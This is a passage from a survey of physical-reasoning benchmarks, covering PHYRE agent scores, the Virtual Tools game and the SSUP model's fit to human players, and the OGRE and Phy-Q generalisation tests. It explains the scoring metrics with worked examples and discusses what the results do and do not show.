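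Li and colleagues then tested whether knowing the exact motion would help an agent. They gave a video classifier true frames from the simulator, one second apart. It scored 73.5 within templates and 46.0 across them with only the opening frame, 86.8 and 73.8 with four frames, and about 95 on both with eight. The eight-frame result may overstate the value of accurate prediction, because eight seconds of film will often include the ending, and recognising that two balls are touching takes little physical reasoning. A film that freezes early could also indicate success, because PHYRE's simulator stops as soon as the goal is met and the researchers padded short films by repeating the last frame. These doubts apply less to the four-frame result.

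Finally, Li and colleagues replaced the true future frames with three generated by a video-prediction network, and gave these to the same classifier along with the opening frame. When they trained the predictor first and then froze it, the agent scored 64.9 and 44.3, worse than with the opening frame alone. When they trained both parts together, it scored 75.2 and 46.4, about the same as with the opening frame alone. Yet the jointly trained predictor was much less accurate, with an error thirteen times larger than the frozen one's on familiar templates. Li and colleagues suggest that joint training lets the network make little use of the predicted frames and rely mostly on the opening one.

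Ahmed, Bakhtin and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Reasoning Using Dynamics-Aware Models*, had already found a way to use motion without relying on a forecast. They trained a DQN to predict whether a placement would work and, at the same time, to match its internal summary of the scene and placement to a short clip of what then happened, picking that clip out from those of other attempts. At test time the agent drops the matching task and only scores placements. It reached 86.2 within templates and 41.9 across them. In a controlled comparison, another version of this training signal, based on how similar two attempts' trajectories were, raised the score on familiar templates but made no difference on new ones.

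### What the score measures

AUCCESS depends only on the order in which an agent tries its placements. Agents with and without a forecast both reach about 85 on familiar templates, so that score isn't evidence that an agent simulates anything. Even an agent with a forward model may not rely on it, since the jointly trained network apparently made little use of its own.

Some researchers still hold that explicit simulation is necessary and that the forecasts so far have just been too poor. Girdhar and colleagues open their paper with the sentence "Physical reasoning requires forward prediction." The evidence is that forecasting helps more when a puzzle has more objects, and that true frames raise the cross-template score far above any image classifier's score so far.

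A forward model can also be reused for many goals, while a classifier that has learned to predict whether green will touch blue for three seconds needs retraining if the goal changes. Qi and colleagues demonstrated this in simulated billiards, where they used the same kind of predictor to choose shots for two goals: bringing the balls to a given arrangement, and making the struck ball hit the other two. It succeeded at the second goal 57% of the time, compared with 9.5% for random shots.

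Li and colleagues answer that some physical reasoning may not need a forecast. They think a network can learn general spatial and physical knowledge from outcomes alone, for example that the red ball should start close to a moving object in order to affect it. The positions that their classifier rated highly closely matched the areas where solutions lie. They still expect simulation to work better if forecasts become much more accurate. They also note that their view is compatible with the hypothesis that people have a mental physics engine, which researchers have tested more directly with the Virtual Tools game.

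Both sides can be right about PHYRE. The image classifier shows that an agent can reach the best published scores without forecasting, and the results with true frames show how much higher scores could go. As with the DQN, neither result shows whether the classifier has learned some physics or just a useful shortcut.

A more informative test would check something other than how an agent ranks placements. *Reusable Slotwise Mechanisms* (2023) includes such a test for a model that predicts the motion of separate objects. Blue objects were always fixed floors during training, but in the test the researchers made the blue object a ball. The model predicted the ball's movement reasonably well but distorted its shape. An agent that outputs only a score for each placement can't be tested this way because it doesn't output a predicted path.

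### The best specialised scores

All the scores in this table are for the one-ball tier and, except for the last row, are averages over the ten official splits.

| Agent | Year | Forecasts motion when playing? | Within templates | Across templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2019 | No | 77.6 | 36.8 |
| Girdhar and colleagues, forecast off | 2020 | No | 76.7 | 40.7 |
| Girdhar and colleagues, forecast on | 2020 | Yes | 80.0 | 40.3 |
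| Qi and colleagues | 2020 | Yes | 85.2 | 42.2 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 2021 | No | 86.2 | 41.9 |
| Li and colleagues, vision transformer | 2022 | No | 84.2 | 56.3 (splits not stated) |

The best scores are therefore 86.2 on familiar templates, set in 2021, and 56.3 on new ones, set in 2022. The score on new templates is level with that of the online DQN from 2019. This tie is easy to overlook because most later papers use the ordinary DQN as their baseline, as Melnik and colleagues note.

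The gap between within-template and cross-template scores has not closed. It was 41 points for the DQN in 2019, 43 for Qi and colleagues' agent and 44 for Ahmed and colleagues' agent, so progress on familiar templates slightly widened it. The vision transformer's gap is 28 points, but the same comparison gives Qi and colleagues' region proposal network a gap of 35 rather than 43, so part of the narrowing probably comes from the choice of splits. The pattern is the same in the two-ball tier, where Ahmed and colleagues' agent beat the ordinary DQN by ten points within templates and by one across them.

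*I-PHYRE* (2023) reports similar results for a related game in which the player removes objects at chosen moments. Its trained agents did nearly as well when the objects in a familiar game were moved slightly, but struggled with newly designed games.

These records may reflect how few projects have tried to beat them as much as the limits of current methods. Several later projects used PHYRE's scenes without taking on the hardest test. *SlotFormer* (Wu, Dvornik and colleagues, 2022) played only puzzles from familiar templates. In *Object-centric Denoising Diffusion Models for Physical Reasoning*, Lange, Engelhardt and colleagues (2025) predicted all the steps of a trajectory at once, so that a model could work backward from the desired ending to where the red ball should go. But they found the scenes quite challenging and left out the placement task. The newest agents trained on PHYRE are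 vision-language models, and the best one in *ICPRL* (2026) solved about 40% of its puzzles within ten attempts.

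## Virtual Tools: comparing people and a model on the same puzzles

Virtual Tools is a puzzle game in which a player adds one object to a two-dimensional scene to get something red into a green area. Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, three cognitive scientists at MIT who later helped build a related test called OGRE, designed it at about the same time as PHYRE, mainly to learn how people solve such puzzles. In *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (2020), they recorded people playing the game and built a program that plays the same levels using a noisy physics engine. According to the mental simulation hypothesis, people do this too. The program mostly had trouble with the same levels as people. But its designers gave it the engine, so it can't show that people have one or how they could have acquired it.

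### The game and one of its levels

Each level offers three "tools", which are unfamiliar shapes such as blocks, wedges and hooks. The scene is frozen while the player picks one tool and places it, without turning it, in any free spot outside the grey areas. Gravity then switches on. Black objects stay fixed, and blue and red ones can move. If the red object misses the green area, the player resets the scene and tries again. With three tools and a scene 600 pixels wide and high, Parés-Morlans and colleagues count 1,080,000 possible actions.

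In the level Falling (A), a red ball sits in an open container, and the goal is to make the ball touch the floor. The easier solution is to put an object under the container, which unbalances it so that it tips over and spills the ball. Many people start from above instead, where an L-shaped tool looks as if it could hook the container and flip it, but that takes precise placement.

Allen and colleagues designed 30 levels by hand, 20 for their main experiment and 10 to check the results. *The Tools Challenge*, a longer 2019 preprint by Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, sorts the first 20 by the idea needed to solve each one. In some, the player has to launch the ball, directly or through another object. Others involve propping something up, knocking it out of the way or tipping it over. The players did not see these categories or the levels' names.

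Twelve of the 20 levels form six pairs, and the two levels in each pair look almost the same but need different solutions. In Table (A), the ball has to roll across a tabletop into a container, so the player has to support the table. In Table (B), the goal is the floor, so the player has to dislodge the table and make room for the ball. Anyone who memorised the answer to one level of a pair and used it on the other would fail.

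### How people played

Allen and colleagues recruited 94 people online. After some free practice and two easy warm-up levels, each person played 14 levels: the eight unpaired ones and one from each pair. People could make as many attempts as they liked, but the researchers counted any solution after two minutes as a failure.

On average, people solved 81% of the levels and made 4.5 attempts at each. The share of people who solved a level ranged from 31% to 100%, and the average number of attempts per level ranged from 1.5 to 9.4.

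People usually failed at first, then adjusted the tool's position if the attempt had nearly worked or looked for another idea if it had been hopeless. One player on Launch (B) first laid a tool down as a bridge, perhaps expecting the ball to start rolling by itself. When it didn't, the player tried to hit it, and after several attempts found that a tool could swing around a fixed ledge and strike the ball. The player then took a few more attempts to get the position right. The ordinary DQN in PHYRE doesn't correct its attempts in this way.

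People seem to have done most of this learning within individual levels rather than across them. They solved 76% of their first three levels and 86% of their last three, but they didn't need reliably fewer attempts as the session went on. They paid attention to details from the start. In four of the six pairs of levels, the researchers could tell from people's first placements which of the two levels they were playing.

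### Sample, simulate, update

Allen and colleagues built the Sample, Simulate, Update (SSUP) model to explain this behaviour. It starts with a simple bias about where to place tools, tests possible actions in a physics engine before trying them, and adjusts that bias after both simulated and real attempts.

The model first samples actions from a prior, a built-in guess about which actions are worth considering. It picks a movable object at random and proposes a spot above or below it, within the object's width or slightly to either side. All three tools are equally likely. The prior includes only the idea that a tool should go where it might affect something, with no knowledge of levers or bridges.

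**Simulate.** The model then runs the proposed placement through the same physics engine that runs the game, with random errors added to each collision. If two objects would rebound at angle $\phi$ with bounciness $e$, the model uses slightly different values:

$$\phi' \sim \text{Normal}(\phi, \sigma_\phi), \qquad e' \sim \text{Normal}(e, \sigma_e), \quad e' > 0$$

The two $\sigma$ values set the size of the errors. All the uncertainty comes from collisions, so it grows with each collision. The model simulates every placement four times, about as many times as people seemed to simulate each block tower in Battaglia and colleagues' experiments.

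It scores the placement by how much difference the tool makes:

$$r = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{tool}}}{d_{\text{no tool}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{tool}}$ is the minimum distance between a red object and the green area during a simulation, averaged over the four simulations, and $d_{\text{no tool}}$ is the minimum distance if the player does nothing. A placement that reaches the goal every time scores 1, one that leaves the minimum distance unchanged scores 0, and one that increases it scores below 0. The preprint reports that this reward worked much better than plain distance to the goal.

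**Decide whether to act.** If the score is above a fixed threshold, the model makes the placement in the real game. Otherwise it evaluates another. If none of five proposals passes the threshold, it tries the best one it has simulated so far. This may be why both people and the model sometimes open with a move that does almost nothing.

**Update.** The model's current preferences make up its policy, written $\pi_\theta$. The policy consists of a probability for each tool and, for each tool, a bell-shaped spread of positions around a centre. After each imagined or real placement $a$, the model changes the policy's adjustable numbers $\theta$ by

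$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction of change that would make placement $a$ more likely, and multiplying by $r$ makes the step larger for better placements. If the width $\sigma$ of the spread stays fixed, the rule for a tool's horizontal centre $\mu$ becomes

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \alpha\, r\, \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

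so the centre moves towards placements that helped and away from any that did harm. After a real failure, the model also simulates the other two tools in the same spot, in case the position was right and the tool wrong. To avoid getting stuck on one idea, it occasionally draws a proposal from the original prior.

Here is an example from Falling (A), with invented numbers. Suppose that without a tool the ball stays in the container and never gets closer than 20 pixels to the floor. The model first simulates dropping a small block from above. In four simulations, the ball gets to within 20, 20, 20 and 16 pixels of the floor, an average of 19, so the score is $1 - 19/20 = 0.05$ and the model doesn't act. Next it simulates placing a block under the container, 40 pixels to the left of that tool's current centre. The distances are 0, 0, 0 and 8, an average of 2, so the score is 0.9 and the model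 makes this placement in the game.

Suppose the real container rocks and settles back, and the ball gets only to within 8 pixels of the goal, for a score of 0.6. If $\alpha/\sigma^2$ is 0.1, the centre for that tool moves $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 40 = 2.4$ pixels to the left. The model then simulates the other two tools in the same position. If a taller one scores 0.95, that tool and positions near this one become more likely. The model will probably propose a taller tool under the container next.

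In the experiment, the model solved this level faster than people. Its prior is as likely to generate a position below an object as one above it, while people tended to try from above first.

### How closely the model matches people

Allen and colleagues ran the model 250 times on each of the 20 levels. Across levels, the correlation between the model's results and people's was 0.71 for average number of attempts and 0.86 for solution rate. They also tested two alternative models, as well as versions of the full model with one part removed. The first alternative, "parameter tuning", keeps the prior and the simulator, but after each failure it revises its estimates of the objects' density, friction and bounciness instead of its policy for choosing actions. The second is a DQN that, like the full model, updates its policy during each level.

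The last column of the table comes from the preprint and compares success curves. For each level, the researchers plotted the share of people who had solved it after each number of attempts, did the same for the model, and measured the area between the two curves on a scale from 0 to 1. The column adds up these areas over the 20 levels, so a lower total means a closer match.

| Player | Average attempts | Levels solved | Total gap from people |
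|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.48 | 81% | – |
| Full model | 4.24 | 77% | 2.21 |
| Without updating | 5.38 | 69% | 3.78 |
| Without the object-based prior | 5.55 | 61% | 4.05 |
| Without simulation | 5.23 | 59% | 4.37 |
| Parameter tuning | 5.70 | 65% | 3.88 |
| DQN with updating | 7.52 | 34% | 7.95 |
| Random guessing | 8.88 | 32% | 8.04 |

The full model is clearly the closest match to people overall, but its advantage varies by level. In the preprint's per-level figures, it matches people better than the five other models (excluding guessing) on 10 of the 20 levels. On Catapult, it differs from people by 0.06, compared with 0.49 for the version without updating. On Gap, where the player has to keep part of the scene in place, the full model matches people worst of the six.

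The comparison isn't quite even, because people had two minutes and the models had ten attempts. On the hardest levels people averaged more than nine attempts, so some probably made more than ten.

The full model also matches people's individual placements less closely than it matches how hard they found each level. Allen and colleagues couldn't distinguish the models by how well they predicted these placements, except that the DQN did worse than the others. None of the models predicted placements as well as the variation among people would allow. The evidence for the full model therefore comes mostly from success rates and numbers of attempts, which a different process might also produce.

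The researchers ran a second experiment in case they had tuned the model to the first 20 levels. They gave 50 new people ten new levels and kept the model's settings the same. Six of the levels had new designs, which involved balancing and breaking, for example. The correlations were higher than in the first experiment, at 0.85 for attempts and 0.95 for solution rates. Removing the prior or the simulation again made the match worse. Removing the updating made no reliable difference, so the evidence for that part of the model is weaker.

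### Why the DQN did so badly

The DQN solved 34% of the levels, hardly more than random guessing did. To train it, the researchers turned five of the hand-made levels into templates and generated 900 training levels from each. A network trained on a single template usually learned useful placements for it. A network trained on all five learned to launch things, which often works in four of them, but didn't learn to support a table from below.

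This resembles the DQN's trouble with new templates in PHYRE, and Tenenbaum draws a broad conclusion from it. In MIT News' *How humans use objects in novel ways to solve problems*, he contrasts people's learning from a handful of trials with the millions or billions that reinforcement learning needs. But the comparison with SSUP is little evidence about neural networks in general, because the DQN had to work from small images and learn about objects from five kinds of scene, whereas SSUP received the objects' exact positions and a working physics engine. The version of SSUP without simulation is a fairer comparison, since it differs from the DQN mainly in having a ready-made prior. It solved 59% of the levels, so the simple rule of placing tools near movable objects helped more than what the DQN had learned from 4,500 levels.

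### What the built-in engine leaves open

In a video about the paper, Smith, Allen and Tenenbaum (2020) attribute people's skill with tools to their "very rich, internal physical simulation engines". The experiment supports the weaker claim that a physics engine, a crude prior and a simple update rule are enough to produce roughly human patterns of success. As with the block towers, a good fit between the model and human results doesn't prove that people simulate.

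The drop from 77% to 59% without simulation shows that this model depends on its physics engine, but people might solve the puzzles without simulating, using better rules of thumb than "put it near something that moves". In PHYRE, image classifiers that never forecast motion did as well as agents that did, and the Virtual Tools comparison included no classifier of similar strength. However, people managed these levels with almost no practice, while the PHYRE classifiers needed many labelled examples from the game itself. An explanation based on rules of thumb would have to account for where people got them and why they work in scenes people have never seen.

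Allen and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, writing that "structured priors and physical simulators must already be in place" for anyone to solve the levels as fast as people do. They argue that the game draws on knowledge of objects that begins to develop in infancy, so adults already have it and only need to work out how to use it. The parameter-tuning model gives this some support, because revising its physics after every failure matched people no better than doing no updating. There is therefore no sign that people were learning the game's physics as they played. This may be specific to this game, whose objects behave much as one would expect. The researchers think that people would revise their expectations if an object turned out to be unusually heavy or glued down.

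The paper leaves the question of how people acquire a mental physics engine to future work. Machine learning has since made some progress on it. Allen has worked on neural networks that learn to simulate rigid objects, and reports that one predicted real motion better than hand-tuned physics engines after training on as few as 16 recorded trajectories. Such networks show that a program can learn a usable engine from data, but they aren't meant to explain how a child learns one.

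Memory is also a problem, because a game engine keeps track of every object in the scene and people can't hold that many in mind. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose that people start a simulation with almost nothing in it. In their model of a ball falling through obstacles, the simulation at first contains only the ball and the floor. The eyes follow the imagined ball's path, and the model adds an obstacle only when the ball is about to reach it. It drops obstacles that haven't mattered for a while.

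Chen and colleagues report that this model explained people's behaviour better than the alternatives in both the falling-ball task and a maze task. In one version of the maze, people had to uncover hidden obstacles with the mouse while they planned a route. The model's predictions of which obstacles they would uncover correlated with their choices at 0.88, compared with 0.65 for a model that picks the most useful set of obstacles to keep in mind. If this is right, people may simulate a scene without ever having the complete view of it that a physics engine has. The model is still given the rules of motion.

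### A program that scores higher than people

At the end of 2023, Melnik and colleagues knew of no machine-learning solution to Virtual Tools. In 2025, Parés-Morlans and colleagues supplied one with Causal-PIK, which they also tested on PHYRE. On the original 20 levels, with at most ten attempts, Causal-PIK had an AUCCESS of 65, compared with 58 for SSUP, 53 for people and 25 for the DQN.

Causal-PIK learns more from each failure than SSUP does. A network predicts how each candidate placement will first disturb the scene, and the program treats two placements as similar if they would push the same objects in the same direction by about the same amount. If one attempt knocks the ball away from the goal, the program also lowers its estimate of every other placement predicted to do the same, even one on the far side of the scene. When the researchers replaced this measure of similarity with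 the usual assumption that nearby placements have similar results, the score fell to 42.

Causal-PIK still relies on noisy simulations here, as it does in PHYRE, so the result doesn't show that a learned model of physics can replace a built-in one. Causal-PIK's network had also trained on ten variations of each test level, which makes this closer to a within-template test, while people and SSUP had no prior exposure to the levels.

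Causal-PIK is also less like people than SSUP is. Its scores on individual levels correlated with people's at 0.63, compared with 0.71 for SSUP, partly because it solved several levels that people find very difficult. Someone studying the mind would therefore prefer SSUP, even though Causal-PIK would be the better choice for building a capable system, so a single score can't rank models for both purposes.

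### Thinking longer and trying less

People can also reach the same success rate in different ways. *Lifelong learning of cognitive styles for physical problem-solving* (Allen, Smith and colleagues, 2023) tested 70 children aged 5 to 10 and 75 adults. Of these 145 people, 60 had been born with fewer than two hands. Everyone played 14 levels by moving a cursor with one limb, and could give up on a level after 60 seconds. In a test beforehand, those born with fewer than two hands controlled the cursor about as well as the others.

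People with and without limb differences solved about the same share of levels in about the same time, but those with limb differences needed 84% as many attempts. They waited 3.8 seconds longer before the first attempt and 2.8 seconds longer between later ones. The researchers tentatively interpret the extra time as thinking, and suggest that people who often find everyday objects awkward to handle may learn to plan more before they act. They acknowledge that the study can't rule out other differences in how the two groups grew up as the cause.

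The researchers found no reliable difference in the kinds of first attempts the two groups made. People's knowledge of how objects behave doesn't seem to depend on having handled them with two hands.

AUCCESS counts attempts and ignores thinking time, so it would give the study's participants with limb differences higher scores, even though they were no more likely to solve a level and no faster. It also favours programs that run many simulations before each attempt.

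### Carrying a strategy to a new level

SSUP starts every level from scratch. This hardly mattered in the original experiment, since each level needed a different idea. In *Abstract strategy learning underlies flexible transfer in physical problem solving*, Allen, Smith and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people practise one idea repeatedly. In the first of three experiments, 153 people each trained on ten variants of one design, with three attempts per level, then all played the same six test levels.

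Of the people who had trained on tipping, 94% solved the tipping test, compared with 61% of the others. For supporting a table, the figures were 90% and 61%. Practice made no difference on two unrelated levels, so people hadn't just become better at the game. Catapult practice didn't help on the catapult test either, because people who had trained on catapults kept using one when hitting the ball directly would have been easier.

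The second experiment, with 62 people, used test levels that looked different from the training levels but worked on the same principle. This is close to a cross-template test for people. On the new catapult level, 76% of those with relevant training succeeded, compared with 32% of the rest. On the new table level, the figures were 100% and 63%.

The result was reversed on the new tipping level, at 39% against 52%. More than half of the people trained on tipping had learned to tip the container from above, and none of them solved the new level, which could only be solved from below. Of those who had learned to tip from below, 70% solved it. Only 19 people trained on tipping, but the split suggests that people carry over the particular method they have practised rather than a general understanding of tipping.

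In the third experiment, people practised with a ball of one weight and then watched videos of a much heavier and a much lighter one. Many adjusted their first attempt to the new weight, though the effect was statistically reliable in only one of three designs. Most of the others corrected themselves after one failure. On the catapult level, 13 of 15 people then switched to the heaviest tool. A fixed habit of placing the same tool in the same spot wouldn't allow such quick corrections, so the strategies must take the objects' properties into account. All three experiments were exploratory, and the researchers aren't sure whether people recognised the physical principle in the new levels or just a familiar arrangement of objects.

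SSUP has a known weakness on levels that need two strategies in a row. In one level described by Allen and colleagues, the player has to catapult a ball over a barrier to hit a second ball, and the model succeeds only 8% of the time. It keeps knocking a different ball slightly closer to the goal because that earns a small reward, while most catapult shots fall short and earn nothing. A person can work backward from the goal and see that the first step is to get the ball over the barrier.

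Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) study this ability in *Flexible Physical Problem Solving with Strategy Acquisition and Composition*. In two experiments with an extended version of the game, they found that people combine strategies they have learned to solve new levels, working both forward from the starting scene and backward from the goal. Their model stores each strategy as a sequence of physical events, such as one object striking another, and searches on two levels, using both planning and simulation. The published work is a short abstract without figures, so the model's fit can't yet be compared with SSUP's.

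## OGRE and Phy-Q: new objects and new situations

People in the Virtual Tools experiments often reused a practised method on a new level, but this helped only if the method still worked there. Researchers built OGRE and Phy-Q to test how well an AI agent's skills carry over when a task changes. OGRE introduces new kinds of object, while Phy-Q changes the layout but keeps the objects and the physical idea behind the solution. The neural networks tested on them between 2020 and 2022 handled small changes better than large ones, but the reasons for their failures are less clear.

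### New objects in OGRE

The three creators of Virtual Tools and two of the researchers behind PHYRE designed OGRE (Object-based Generalization for Reasoning Environment) to test whether an agent that can reason about some objects can also reason about objects it has never seen (Allen, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020). PHYRE can't test this, because its new templates mostly rearrange the same balls and bars.

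Like PHYRE and Virtual Tools, the two games it builds on, OGRE requires an agent to act. The agent's score depends on how efficiently it solves new tasks, and it gets no credit for good predictions alone. OGRE's general set-up is closer to that of PHYRE, since a program generates the task variants and the designers published no human results, but its focus on strategies is closer to Virtual Tools.

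The test has two levels of difficulty. The easier level uses familiar objects but requires a new strategy. The harder level introduces new types of object, though their material properties resemble those in training. For an agent trained only on balls and straight bars, an easier task might require tipping a bar, when in training the agent had only rolled balls along bars. A harder task might include a hook about as heavy and slippery as the bars, which would catch on a ledge where a bar would slide off.

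Allen and colleagues ran three baseline agents and drew their main conclusion from an image-based DQN. They report that its learned strategies carried over to a limited extent among familiar object types, but not at all to new ones.

The strategy-transfer experiments don't show how people would do on OGRE. In those experiments, people adjusted to much heavier and lighter balls after only watching them move. But the experiments changed an object's weight and kept its shape, while OGRE's harder level does roughly the opposite.

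### Fifteen kinds of problem in Angry Birds

Phy-Q uses a research copy of Angry Birds, a commercial game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. Xue, Pinto and colleagues chose the game partly because its objects can break (*Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence*, 2021). Each pig and block has health points and loses some in every collision, so a shot can hit its target but be too weak to destroy it. The blocks come in twelve shapes and three materials (wood, ice and stone), which differ in density, bounciness and friction.

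An agent chooses where to release each bird. Some birds have a power, such as splitting into three, and the agent chooses when to trigger it. The agent passes a task if it destroys every pig with the birds provided. It can use a screenshot or a symbolic description that lists each object's outline and colours, but neither includes an object's mass or friction. A task may take several shots, so an early shot can spoil a later one, which can't happen in PHYRE. Melnik and colleagues still consider Phy-Q a comparatively simple test for reinforcement learning because the sequences of shots are short.

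The tasks cover fifteen physical scenarios. Research on infants supplied many of them, including rolling, falling, bouncing, stability and differences in weight or width. Others, such as clearing a path or acting within a time limit, come from the problems robots face in homes and workplaces. In one task from the "non-greedy actions" scenario, two pigs sit on a round block above a third pig. The player has to destroy the lower pig first, because after the obvious shot, which destroys the upper two, the block rolls down and seals the entrance to the lower one.

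Each scenario has between two and eight templates, for a total of 75, and each template has 100 tasks. Xue and colleagues use these tasks to test two kinds of generalisation. For local generalisation, which corresponds to PHYRE's within-template test, a learning agent trains on 80 tasks from one template and plays the other 20. For broad generalisation, it trains on some of a scenario's templates and plays the rest. In the rolling scenario, for instance, training includes rolling a bird down a ramp and rolling a round block along a flat surface, and one test template requires rolling the bird along a flat surface.

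This split addresses a criticism of PHYRE's cross-template test, where a test puzzle may require a physical rule that never appeared in training. Xue and colleagues argue that in Phy-Q, the rule behind every test template has already appeared in training.

That is more convincing for some scenarios than for others. "Roll a round object into the pig" is a rule an agent could learn and reuse. The rule for relative height is that objects "with the correct height" have to move, which doesn't specify what makes a height correct. In one training template, the agent should topple the square block on the taller support. In one test template, it should choose the block on the shorter support, because the taller support is too tall for its block to fall through a gap. An agent that had learned to pick the taller support would fail, and it could hardly have learned otherwise from the training examples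 without working out where each block would go.

Xue and colleagues also tried to separate reasoning from aim, because it can be hard to tell whether a person failed a physics puzzle through a bad idea or a clumsy shot. They supply a module that helps plan the bird's path, and they designed tasks that a player who understands the rule can solve at the first attempt. PHYRE puzzles, by contrast, often take several attempts even for a player with the right idea.

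### How the Phy-Q score works

Xue and colleagues first defined the score as an agent's average pass rate over the fifteen scenarios. They later replaced this with a scale modelled on IQ, on which the average person scores 100 and an agent that shoots at random scores 0. An IQ score depends on how far a result lies from the average, measured in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical spread of people's results. With the scaling factor of 13.58 that Xue and colleagues use, a score of this form is

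$$\text{Phy-Q} = 100 + 13.58 \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_i - H_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $P_i$ is the agent's pass rate in scenario $i$, $H_i$ is the average for people, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation among people, and $n$ is the number of scenarios counted.

This example uses invented figures and only two scenarios. People pass 90% of the rolling tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 70% of the timing tasks, with a standard deviation of 20. An agent that passes 20% of the rolling tasks and 10% of the timing tasks is 7 and 3 standard deviations below people, an average of 5, so it scores $100 - 13.58 \times 5 = 32$. A second agent passes 10% and 24%. Its average pass rate is higher, 17% against 15%, but it is 8 and 2.3 standard deviations below people and scores only 30, because each percentage point counts for more in scenarios where people's pass rates vary less.

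This explains why, in the real data, the program Eagle's Wing has a higher average pass rate than Bambirds but a lower Phy-Q score, 12 against 14. A score of 14 is 86 points below the human average, or about 6.3 standard deviations ($86/13.58$). Random shooting is about 7.4 standard deviations below the average, so Bambirds, the best agent on this scale, is about one standard deviation better than guessing.

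### How people and agents did

Xue and colleagues tested nine agents. Four were hand-written programs from AIBIRDS, an annual Angry Birds competition for AI that began in 2012. Bambirds, Eagle's Wing and Datalab had each won it twice. All three choose among preprogrammed strategies, such as hitting a block that supports something heavy. The fourth, Pig Shooter, picks a pig and fires at it.

Four more agents were versions of the DQN. Two worked from screenshots and two from a symbolic grid that marks which type of object is where. One agent in each pair had a "relational" module for learning how objects in a scene relate to one another. The ninth agent shot at random.

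| Player | Familiar templates, % passed | New templates, % passed |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 82.9 |
| Eagle's Wing | 13.7 | 20.0 |
| Datalab | 14.8 | 18.8 |
| Bambirds | 15.4 | 17.8 |
| Relational DQN, symbolic | about 33 | 14 |
| Pig Shooter | 10.5 | 12.8 |
| DQN, symbolic | 33.5 | 12.1 |
| DQN, image | 24.9 | 10.0 |
| Relational DQN, image | about 24 | 9 |
| Random | 3.4 | 4.3 |

The learning agents did about twice as well as the former champions on templates seen in training, but worse on new ones. The new templates don't seem to have been harder, because the hand-written programs, which had no training, passed slightly more tasks in the broad test than in the local one.

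The rule-based agents did well in scenarios that matched the rules their programmers had supplied. Eagle's Wing and Datalab have a rule for rolling round objects and did best in the rolling scenario. Bambirds analyses the spatial relations between blocks and pigs, and did best in the falling and clearing-paths scenarios. Pig Shooter's Phy-Q score was -2, below the random agent's, even though its pass rate was three times as high. Xue and colleagues attribute the low score to the agent always shooting straight at the pigs. This explains the score only if the scenarios that a direct shot can solve carry little or no weight.

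The human result comes from 20 volunteers, who each played two tasks per scenario with up to five attempts at each. A success on the first attempt counted as 100%, on the second as 50%, and on the fifth as 20%. This rule slightly favors people, because someone with a 70% chance of success on every attempt would average about 83%, while an agent with the same chance would get 70%. The gap between people and the best agent is still at least 50 points, and almost all the volunteers solved their tasks within the five attempts.

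Xue and colleagues see the learning agents' drop on new templates as further evidence that deep networks pick up accidental patterns in their training data rather than rules. The scores fit that view, but the agents also had two unrelated handicaps: little practice and no control over the power of their shots. The settings reported for the ordinary DQNs imply at most about 1,600 training games per template, whereas the DQN in PHYRE saw 100,000 simulated placements for every puzzle. The agents chose from 180 shots at different angles, all at full power, although some training templates call for a particular stretch of the slingshot. Even on familiar templates, they failed two tasks in three. With more practice and a choice of power, they might have done better on both tests.

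### What changes between training and test

"Generalisation" means something different in each of these tests, so a result on one is a poor guide to the others.

| Test | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| PHYRE, within templates; Phy-Q, local | Objects, layout, physical idea | Positions and details |
| PHYRE, across templates | Basic objects | Layout, and possibly the physical idea |
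| Phy-Q, broad | Kinds of object, general physical rule | Layout and the exact solution |
| OGRE, familiar objects | Object types | Strategy |
| OGRE, new objects | Similar material properties | Object types |

In Phy-Q's broad test, an agent can fail because it didn't learn the rule from its training templates, but not because an object, such as a triangular block, is new to it. In OGRE's harder level, the difficulty comes entirely from unfamiliar objects. None of these tests changes the laws of motion, but *NovPhy* (2023), a later Angry Birds test, does. In some of its tasks gravity points upwards, and in others a fan blows objects sideways or a storm starts once the first bird is gone.

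### Missing physics or unfamiliar shapes?

The DQN's failure on OGRE's new objects has at least two possible explanations, both of which predict the same bad scores. The network may lack physical knowledge that applies to objects in general. For example, it may have learned where to drop a ball so that it hits a bar, without learning anything about weight, contact or support that would also hold for a hook. Alternatively, it may have some general knowledge but be unable to use it because its visual layers don't represent the new shape as a solid object with edges in particular places.

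Phy-Q provides indirect evidence on whether poor object recognition causes these failures. Its symbolic agents don't have to recognise objects, because their input grid labels the type of object at each location. This raised scores by about nine points on familiar templates. On new templates it raised them by two points for the ordinary DQN and about five for the relational one, and both symbolic agents still passed no more than 14% of the tasks. Poor object recognition therefore explains little of the failure in Phy-Q, but it could still explain much of the failure in OGRE, where the objects are new.

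A direct experiment would train two copies of an agent on the same OGRE tasks, one from pictures and one from exact outlines and materials, then test both on familiar objects in new colours and on objects with new shapes. If only the picture-based agent failed, recognition would be the problem. If both agents handled the new colours but failed with the new shapes, the problem would more likely be physical reasoning.

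This wouldn't be conclusive, since a network can also misread an unfamiliar outline. Having the agent predict the new object's path without choosing an action would help. The blue-ball test in *Reusable Slotwise Mechanisms* worked this way, and the model could still predict the ball's motion even though it failed to reproduce the ball's shape.

Researchers could also do the reverse, changing an object's behaviour while keeping its appearance the same. They could use *NovPhy*, where one variation makes the ordinary round wooden block magnetic, so that it repels others of its kind and attracts everything else. An unfamiliar shape couldn't explain an agent's failure there. But the failure would show that the agent adapts slowly to new physical laws, which is a different weakness from not knowing the usual ones.

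### Newer systems

These results are several years old, and no newer system appears to have a published score on either OGRE or Phy-Q. Vision-language models have played Angry Birds in *DeepPHY*, where they state an angle and a power for each shot, but the set-up is different and doesn't produce a Phy-Q score.

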